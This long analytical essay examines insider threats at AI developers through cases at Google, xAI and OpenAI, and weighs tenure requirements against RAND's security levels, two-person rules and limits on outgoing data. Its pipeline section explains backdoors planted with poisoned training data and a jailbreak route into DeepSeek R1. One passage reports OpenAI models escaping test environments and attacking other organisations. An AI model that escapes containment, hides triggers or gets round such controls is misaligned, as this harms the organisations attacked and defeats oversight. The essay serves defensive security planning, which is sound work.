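In December 2023, Google noticed further uploads that Ding had made while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had kept nothing confidential. Google accepted this for some weeks. It went back through his network activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023 only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. As in Robert Hanssen's case at the FBI, the evidence had been in the logs long before anyone had a reason to read them. Google also found that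 a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door so that he seemed to be at work in the United States.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

xAI's case against Xuechen Li concerns the end of a job. Li joined in early 2024 and helped to train Grok, the company's AI model. In a civil complaint of August 2025, xAI accused him of selling about $7 million of its shares, accepting a job at OpenAI, and copying confidential files to a personal device on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. xAI says he admitted taking files at a meeting the following month, with his lawyer present, but that is the account of the party suing him. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

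If xAI's dates are right, Li copied the material three days before he resigned, so cutting off his access at resignation would have been too late. An employee who has privately decided to leave has much less to lose by taking something, and so does a North Korean remote worker who has been dismissed. A waiting period covers only the start of a job, so it wouldn't prevent this kind of theft. An employer would have to notice the copying, ideally while it was happening.

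### The recorder in OpenAI's executive meeting room

Alfozan is a Saudi national who has been a legal resident of the United States since September 2020. *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (Combs, 2026) reports that he worked at Meta before OpenAI. He joined OpenAI's product team as an engineer in July 2025.

Most of this account comes from the prosecution. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes an FBI affidavit that covers events from about mid-August 2026. Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where staff usually met external partners. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building an audio recorder that would encrypt what it stored. The FBI thinks this was Alfozan, partly because the account referred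 to his own chatbot account. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

The recorder was a circuit board about the size of a thumb, with a microphone and a memory card. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan hid it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room on about 28 September. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. Only they and their assistants could book it, and Alfozan was not authorised to enter. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded him near it on ten days that month, including for more than four hours on the 28th.

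OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the company says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and which employee had planted it. It then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. That day security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room and removed a second recording board. He later wrote to the company about things missing from the bag, listing cash, headphones and sunglasses.

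The FBI arrested him on 9 October, after OpenAI had spent nine days collecting evidence without telling him. Prosecutors say he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Twitter, by contrast, confronted Alzabarah, who fled less than 15 hours later. Waiting was also risky, because a suspect who is still at work can do more damage, but OpenAI already held the recorder and could watch the room.

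Nobody has recovered any files from the memory card, so it isn't clear whether the device captured a conversation. Alfozan faces a single charge under the federal Wiretap Act, which covers attempted as well as successful interception of speech and carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is set for 20 January 2027. The trial judge has said he is worried that the defence isn't getting all the evidence it should. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

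### Saudi contacts and the November filings

Prosecutors have alleged that Alfozan has links to the Saudi government but have not charged him with espionage or with acting as a foreign agent. In October they said he had often been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they also claim that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country after the arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount, an offer that magistrate judge Alex Tse called "problematic".

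Tse first held Alfozan without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi contacts are clearly relevant to that risk, but they are weaker evidence about the recorder, because a government may help a well-connected citizen in trouble without having told him to do anything.

The allegations grew in November. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), an AI-written Swedish digest of New York Times and Bloomberg reports, mentions dozens of recorded meetings, on subjects including customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government. The digest is a second-hand account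 of one side's filing, but if it is accurate, the device behind the television was a small part of what he is alleged to have done.

The defence had argued a few days earlier that the case was shrinking. In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), it said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly assuming their investigation was complete.

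On 24 November Tse agreed to release him. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He must pay half of a $1 million bond, and three long-standing friends are guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Bail depends on whether a defendant is likely to come to court, so neither of Tse's decisions establishes what Alfozan did or for whom.

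The November allegations also make the timing less certain, because the reports give no dates for the uploads, photographs or other recordings. If any of these happened before late September 2026, the first alleged hostile act came before the recorder. An upload before July 2026 would have fallen within his first year.

### Gates of 6, 12 and 24 months

The table uses the first hostile act with a known date. For Alfozan, that means the recorder, and the true interval could be shorter.

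| Person and company | Joined | First dated hostile act, proved or alleged | Time in the job | Gates still closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter | 3 November 2013 | 12 December 2014 | 13 months | 24-month |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | July 2025 | About 28 September 2026 | 14 months | 24-month |
| Li, xAI | Early 2024 | 25 July 2025 | About 17 months | 24-month |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | August 2013 | 21 May 2015 | 21 months | 24-month |
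| Ding, Google | 2019 | May 2022 | At least 28 months | None |

Neither a six-month nor a 12-month gate would have stopped any of these acts, although Abouammo's first look-up came less than six weeks after a 12-month gate would have opened. The result is the same if Alfozan's search for a suitable room, after about 13 months, counts as his first step.

A 24-month waiting period looks much better, since four of the five insiders acted before it would have ended. But it would have kept only two of those four from ever getting access. Abouammo left Twitter after 18 months, and Li left xAI after about 17.

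For Alzabarah, the waiting period would have ended in August 2015. By then he had in fact looked up most of the accounts on the FBI's list, and he would have had to make those lookups later. The waiting period would have protected users for the summer but perhaps no longer, because he would still have had more than three months before Twitter confronted him, and his busiest day in June shows that one day could be enough.

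A longer gate might also have changed whom the Saudi official approached. Almutairi was already talking to Alzabarah in February 2015, while Abouammo was still looking up accounts, so the official wasn't relying on one person. The official could have looked for an employee who had passed the gate. That might have been difficult, because Almutairi described Alzabarah as the only Saudi working at Twitter, and the official may have had few others he could easily befriend. At best, the gate would have left him with nobody suitable for a while.

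A 24-month rule would have been nearly unworkable at xAI. The company was founded in March 2023, so no employee could have completed two years' service before March 2025. Li's job was to help train the model, which he couldn't have done without seeing how it was trained. Ding also needed many of the files he took. Twitter, by contrast, could have permanently withheld users' private details from Abouammo and Alzabarah without making their work any harder.

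### Acts that went around the rules

Abouammo, Alzabarah and Ding used permissions their employers had given them, and xAI says Li did too. A long enough waiting period could in principle have withheld those permissions. The recorder at OpenAI involved no such permission. OpenAI already barred Alfozan from the room for as long as he wasn't an executive or an executive's assistant, so a two-year tenure requirement would have been a weaker rule.

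Alfozan allegedly used the ordinary access of an employee. He could walk around the building, stay near the room for hours unchallenged, and ask an internal assistant where important people met. An employer could delay some of this by escorting new staff or limiting what they can learn from the assistant. Few companies would want to do so for more than a few weeks, and by September 2026 Alfozan had been there for over a year. A lock that opened only for authorised people, or a camera in the room from the start, would have been more useful than a longer wait.

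The uploads and photographs, if they happened, are harder to classify. It is unclear from the reports whether Alfozan was entitled to read those files. If he was, a gate could have delayed him, but he may instead have found a way to see files he wasn't entitled to read. Photographing a screen also lets someone copy information without any file leaving the company's network.

A recorder in a meeting room can't copy model weights, but it could help someone who meant to take them later. Executives' conversations about a coming model would be a good guide to when the stakes, in Axelrod and Iliev's sense, were highest.

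### Why five cases can't give a rate

None of this evidence shows that anyone joined in order to spy. The Saudi official met Abouammo seven months after Twitter hired him, and according to the FBI, Almutairi first phoned Alzabarah 18 months after Alzabarah was hired. Alzabarah had come to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi government scholarship, but that is an ordinary way to study abroad and long predates the case. Ding's known offer from China came about three years after he started at Google, and Li is accused of taking files as he left for a competitor. The reports on Alfozan don't give a date for his first contact with the Saudi royal family, so it may have come before or after July 2025. A well-prepared infiltrator might leave a similar record, and outsiders can't rule that out.

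These cases also don't show that the second year is especially dangerous. At a company that doubles its staff every year and loses nobody, half the employees at any moment are in their first year, and three-quarters have served for less than two years. Four of these five people acted within two years, which is about what one would expect at such a company even if length of service made no difference. None of the five is known to have acted in the first year, which may mean that newcomers seldom act at once. But one official recruited two of the five, so their cases aren't independent, and Alfozan's may not count because the allegations against him are undated.

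The five are also not a complete list. In another case involving Google, a federal grand jury in San Jose charged Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali with conspiring to steal trade secrets (*Indictment*, 2026). Companies may deal with other incidents privately, and they can't report those they never discover. As with the records of spies, there are no figures on the loyal staff who held the same access.

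## Waiting periods for model weights, training pipelines and oversight roles at AI developers

A tenure requirement sets the same condition for access to model weights, training pipelines and oversight roles, although insiders can abuse them in very different ways. A thief needs to copy the weights only once. A change to a training pipeline can do harm months later, and a dishonest reviewer can do harm by saying nothing. The best-known advice on securing AI developers focuses more on how many people have access and what each can do alone than on how long they have served.

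### RAND's five security levels

That advice is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level. Level 3 covers insiders and organised criminals, and level 4 covers most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups. Level 5 covers most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and in 2024 RAND thought nobody could reach it yet.

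RAND's main defence against insiders at level 3 is to limit how many people can access the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on them through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Everyone with access to the weights undergoes extensive screening every six months, and their permissions expire unless someone renews them. Level 4 adds a reliability programme like those for nuclear weapons staff, and at level 5 nobody may work with the system alone.

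The personnel measures for levels 3 and 4 do not include a minimum length of service. Unlike a waiting period, expiring permissions remove access as time passes, which limits privilege creep.

RAND describes "candidate placement", in which a state trains people before they apply for sensitive jobs. This costs more than recruiting an existing insider, but RAND thinks it can secure more reliable access. Many employers look for similar qualities, so a state can train its agents first and choose the company later. A two-year wait may add little to the years such a state already spends preparing.

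Later work has concentrated on level 5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, who are working out how to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of the requirements. Its section on security architecture has five levels of sensitivity with graduated vetting. This differs from a tenure requirement, since an employer can vet someone thoroughly before their first day.

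*SL5 Standard for AI Security* also lists personnel vetting among its open questions, and assumes that attackers may spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The sponsor in the earlier invented example, who spent $480,000 on a two-year wait, would have used less than 0.05% of that budget.

### What developers have disclosed

Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3. A few might have been attempting parts of level 4, and some were well behind. If that was right, many companies had only begun to defend themselves against their own staff. The estimate was informal, because developers don't publish their levels. They have also had 18 months to improve since then.

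Reports from late 2026 suggest that OpenAI had a lot of work to do on security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who told executives that the company wasn't securing its models well enough during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to be released on time. OpenAI's models later escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations.

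According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anybody with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain the model weights. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure.

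Developers have also begun to hire former counterintelligence staff, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and a former FBI agent has run its corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It says it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

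In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says that people have sought jobs at the company under false identities and that it expects more to do so. It also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

None of the measures these companies describe is a tenure requirement, but a company might have such a rule and keep it private, since an infiltrator who read it would know how long to wait. Outside experts have not been asking for tenure requirements, at least in response to the recording device at OpenAI. The researchers consulted for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) wanted tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

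### Few people near the weights

Suppose 1,000 people at a developer can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year, regardless of tenure. The chance that at least one tries is 39%. If the company doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, a two-year tenure requirement limits access to 250 people and cuts the chance to 12%. Giving access only to the 20 people whose jobs most require it cuts the chance to 1%.

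In this example, the tenure requirement helps only by reducing the number of people with access, which a developer can do directly. A smaller group might attract more attention from recruiters. But even if each of the 20 became ten times as likely to attempt a theft, the chance of an attempt would be about 10%, slightly lower than with the tenure requirement.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said that weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Its practicality depends largely on what researchers need to do. Many want to run a model, adjust it or study its behaviour, and RAND describes interfaces that would let them do some of this without being able to read the weights. These interfaces would remove one of the main obstacles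 to widening access in steps, which is that people otherwise have either full access to the weights or none.

Limiting how much data can leave a secure system also helps. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might be almost as useful, and advises developers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one person would need 100 months, or more than eight years.

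Like a tenure requirement, this limit forces a thief to wait, but the thief has to keep copying during the wait, and the copying can be detected. If the chance of detection were about 2% a month, as the Pentagon thefts suggested, a thief would have only a 13% chance of going undetected for 100 months, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

Fifty people working together, or one intruder using 50 accounts, could do it in two months, so a developer also needs a limit on the total. RAND gives the example of 1% of the weights' size a year. Its experts again disagreed, with some thinking the measure extremely useful and others thinking it would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work. RAND also notes that the approach would fail if much smaller models became dangerous.

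A tenure requirement makes more sense for the 20 people who can make copies. A company of any size can probably find 20 suitable people with two years' service, so the rule would be a small burden and might screen out an infiltrator. But managers might come to treat two years' service as a reason to grant access, and the rule would then gradually enlarge the group it was meant to protect.

### Changes to a training pipeline

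RAND's framework deals with theft and mostly leaves out tampering. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) find no equivalent framework for protecting a model from secret changes. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice in performance tests, but a subverted model might behave normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase the attacker has chosen.

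Training data is a good place to hide such a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. If a collection of 100 million documents contained 250 malicious ones, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. The poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the trained model, so examining the weights may not reveal who was responsible.

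The delay between the act and its discovery can be long. Suppose an engineer joins in January 2025, completes a two-year waiting period in January 2027, and adds poisoned data that March. The developer releases the model in September, and somebody discovers the problem nine months later, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. By then, in June 2028, the engineer may have left, and if the company keeps its logs for only a year, it no longer has a record of the change.

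The waiting period therefore matters less for a pipeline than what happens after it. A developer needs to know who added each set of data, where it came from and which models it went into. Without such records, it might have to distrust everything the engineer had touched, as Lasse Collin had to do with Jia Tan's work on xz Utils. Banerjee and Aarne recommend provenance records and logs that nobody can alter. They also recommend testing models for hidden behaviour and monitoring them in use, since records can't prevent every attack.

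RAND recommends that at least two people approve each change to code that can reach the weights, with no way to bypass this requirement. At level 4, at least 24 hours must also pass between the proposal and approval of any change to the weights' interface, so that other staff can object. A developer could apply both rules to training code. The 24-hour rule is a waiting period for changes instead of people, so it applies equally to all engineers, however long they have worked there. It also makes a stolen account less useful, because an intruder can't propose and approve a change while the account's owner is asleep.

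The best evidence for restricting newcomers comes from a case with few public details. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites press reports that an intern sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code without authorisation. If the allegation is true, a rule that kept people out of training code for their first six months might well have prevented it, since many internships end sooner. Mandatory review might also have prevented it, and would still have let the intern do useful work.

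Neither waiting periods nor graduated access would stop an outsider from poisoning public data, because doing so does not require a job at the developer. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher put malicious text into public code repositories, and that the developer of the DeepSeek R1 model then trained on it. The text later let users get around the model's safety restrictions.

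Training methods are also worth stealing, and they are harder to contain than weights. As Thiergart points out, a valuable one may take only a few lines of code. A limit on outgoing data won't stop someone from photographing or remembering those lines. A waiting period can keep newcomers from seeing them, but only if the company has first separated them from the code that every new engineer needs. The company can then also withhold them permanently from long-serving staff who don't need them.

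### Independence in oversight roles

A security officer or safety evaluator with ten years' service knows how the company works, where people cut corners and whom to ask. They may also own shares in the company, have past decisions to defend and be friends with people they check. Even an honest colleague may find it hard to question people they like. Robert Hanssen's long service at the FBI gave him access and reduced suspicion of him.

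AI developers have recently given deep access to newcomers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within agreed areas of work, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

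A two-year tenure requirement would have kept all these people out until late 2028. It would also have excluded the former intelligence officers whom OpenAI and Anthropic recently hired, unless their government service counted. Much of the value of such hires comes from their experience elsewhere. OpenAI makes the same point about its technical defences, and is bringing in researchers from a company called Cathedral to test them alongside its own teams.

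A sponsor who can't place somebody at an AI developer might try an outside evaluator instead, which may have fewer security staff and less money for vetting. If the evaluator works with several developers, a single infiltrator there could learn about all of them. An evaluator should therefore have only the access its task requires. Someone who checks whether a risk report is accurate needs to read internal documents and question staff, but rarely needs to copy weights or alter training data. Under RAND's rules for level 4, third parties never get access to the weights, and most oversight is possible without that access.

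For some of these jobs, a maximum term might be more useful than a minimum one. A company could replace its embedded evaluators every two or three years, before friendships and habits made them less willing to object. It would lose experience each time and have to train the replacements. Staggering the terms would reduce that loss, because only one or two people on a team of six would leave at a time.

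Access is not enough if managers can ignore what an oversight team finds. The two OpenAI employees in The Straits Times' report had noticed a real weakness and told the right people. Longer service might have given them more influence, but the formal power to stop the tests would have done so too. At level 4, RAND recommends giving the security team a veto over decisions that could undermine security. It also recommends telling all employees how to report suspicions outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

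### What a gate costs a growing company

The faster a company grows, the smaller the share of its staff who meet a tenure requirement. If headcount grows by a factor g each year and nobody leaves, the share with at least T years' service is 1/gᵀ. If a fraction a of staff leave each year, whatever their length of service, the share falls to ((1 − a)/g)ᵀ.

The table gives the share of staff who would qualify under different rules if nobody left.

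| Yearly growth in headcount | 6-month rule | 12-month rule | 24-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 82% | 67% | 44% |
| 100% | 71% | 50% | 25% |

With a doubling headcount and 15% of staff leaving each year, the share who qualify under the 24-month rule drops from 25% to 18%.

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people within a year, apparently 2023, and that OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 between February and late that year. By the end of Anthropic's year of growth, at most 28% of its staff could have worked there for a full year. Both companies are much larger now and may be growing more slowly in percentage terms, which would make a tenure requirement easier to bear.

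At a company that doubles in size every year, a 24-month waiting period would leave only ten people in a typical team of 40 able to change the training code. Those ten would have to do all the sensitive work and review one another's changes while their 30 colleagues waited for them. Managers would soon ask for exceptions, probably for the most talented new recruits, and a capable infiltrator would try to be one of them. As with the xz project, the pressure to make exceptions would be greatest when the team was most overworked.

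The rule could also slow improvements in security. If OpenAI had reserved sensitive security work for people with two years' service, it might have struggled to move a quarter of its production engineers to that work in August. A six-month rule would be much less disruptive, since 71% of staff would qualify even at a company that was doubling every year. It would also give managers time to verify a new employee's identity and see how they work, but it would be only a small obstacle to a patient infiltrator.

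### If the critical period is a year or two away

A waiting period usually only delays theft by a patient adversary, but delay could be enough if a short stretch of time matters far more than what follows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

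Under a two-year rule, somebody who joined a developer in January 2027 would get sensitive access in January 2029. If the decisive events happen in 2027 or 2028, that access will come too late, even if the person is patient and nobody ever suspects them. This is the best argument for a long waiting period at an AI developer. The simple model of the waiting adversary leaves it out because the prize in that model keeps its value throughout the wait. At an AI developer, the prize might lose much of its value before the wait ends, just as a change to other software was about to make the xz backdoor useless.

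The two-year rule does not stop infiltrators who joined early enough. By the end of 2027, everyone who joined before 2026 will have at least two years' service. States have known for years that AI is valuable, and a state that practises candidate placement may already have people in several companies.

A waiting period helps most where infiltrators are rare. Suppose a company doubles in size every year and infiltrators join in proportion to hiring. A two-year rule then leaves about a quarter of them with access. If an average of 0.4 infiltrators would otherwise have access, the rule lowers the chance that at least one does from 33% to about 10%. If the average would otherwise be four, the chance falls only from 98% to 63%. Nobody outside the AI companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows how rare infiltrators are.

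A sponsor with a deadline can also recruit an employee who has already qualified. At Twitter, the Saudi official and his intermediary took three to six months to get from first contact to the first improper look-up. A similar approach in early 2027 would leave plenty of time. Recruiters can also lie about who they are. According to RAND, a recruiter can tell an employee who wants more openness that the aim is transparency, or tell one who wants slower AI progress that the aim is to slow it down. An employee might then help a hostile state while believing they were helping the public. Such stories could be quite persuasive when many staff worry about what their employer is building.

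A developer that took the forecast seriously could freeze access instead. It would decide now who needs access to the weights during the critical period, vet those people intensively, and add others only when someone left or a new need arose. Under a two-year rule, everyone who joined during 2025, including any infiltrators, would qualify during 2027. A freeze can also last as long as the danger does, which is useful because the forecast may be wrong by years.

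Both measures would restrict a company when it was under the most pressure to move quickly. Some of that pressure might ease if AI systems took over more of the research and fewer people needed access. But those systems would need access themselves, and each new one would start without a track record.

### What a gate adds to other measures

The table compares a two-year tenure requirement with four alternatives.

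| Measure | Effect on an infiltrator | Effect on an insider who turns after two years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year tenure requirement | Delays access, with some chance of detection | None | Excludes most staff at a fast-growing company |
| Two-person rule | Needs an accomplice or a careless colleague | The same | The second person may not understand or may defer |
| Narrow permissions | Can reach only what the job requires | The same | No protection when the job requires the asset |
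| Limits on outgoing data | Slows the copying of large files | The same | Small secrets can still leave |
| Continuous vetting | May expose a false identity or odd finances | May expose new debts or contacts | Many insiders leave no sign in the records |

At a detection rate of 1% a month, a two-year wait leaves 79% of infiltrators undetected and able to steal. Under a two-person rule, a second approver who recognised and refused 95% of improper requests would let 5% of first attempts succeed, and each refusal would expose the person who asked. Even an approver who missed half of the improper requests would stop a larger share of thefts than the waiting period. This comparison covers only thefts that need approval, which excludes photographing a screen, for example. It also assumes that the approver is honest and understands the request, which was not always true of Bruce Ivins's junior colleagues.

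Narrow permissions probably come first, because the other measures are easier to run when they cover fewer people. A company can have two people approve each request from 20 employees and review those employees' finances twice a year, but would struggle to do so for 2,000. However, Thiergart thinks that separating information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would make AI companies unacceptably unproductive, since researchers often get ideas from one another's work. This objection applies more to hiding research results from colleagues than to stopping them from copying weights.

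Continuous vetting lacks good information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that ordinary background checks may not catch state-backed infiltrators, and that AI companies need something closer to a government security clearance. Thiergart agrees that these companies need a new system but considers the American clearance process too slow for them. RAND's six-monthly screening would at least keep the information recent, since a new debt or arrest would be three months old on average when someone saw it.

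When these other measures work, a waiting period modestly reduces the number of infiltrators further. It helps more in the first few months, when the company is still checking a new employee's identity and references and is likely to discover a North Korean remote worker. After that, the company learns less from each additional month of good work, while the employee still cannot do part of the job.

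### New and foreign staff

A tenure requirement is fairer than a rule based on nationality because it applies to all newcomers, but it still burdens honest people. A researcher who spends two years away from a company's most important work may miss the experience and credit that lead to promotion. Someone whose right to live in the country depends on their job may find it harder to quit if the wait is longer than the company promised.

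Companies can reduce this problem by telling applicants about the waiting period before they accept a job, giving them other worthwhile work while they wait, and setting a date for the decision on access. They should also record exceptions, because otherwise managers may waive the waiting period mainly for people who remind them of themselves.

Thiergart says that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and that some would be hard to replace in their posts. Relying on ordinary US security clearances, which are generally for citizens, would exclude many of them. Thiergart instead proposes welcoming anyone who wants to contribute and can pass new checks designed for the industry. Those checks would have to deal with foreign records that may be hard to obtain, and a missing record is not evidence of disloyalty.

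Excluding people by nationality would be a blunt measure. If one foreign employee in 1,000 were hostile, a ban would remove 999 loyal employees along with the hostile one. The sponsor could also still recruit citizens. All 209 people in Herbig's study of espionage were Americans, and so was Ahmad Abouammo, whom the Saudi official recruited at Twitter. Discrimination law in many countries would also restrict such a ban.

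A hostile government may be able to pressure some foreign employees by threatening their relatives at home. RAND cites reports that both Russia and China have done this. An employee in that position needs to be able to tell the company without losing their job or visa. An employee whose colleagues treat them as a suspect because of their nationality has more reason to keep quiet and do what the government asks.
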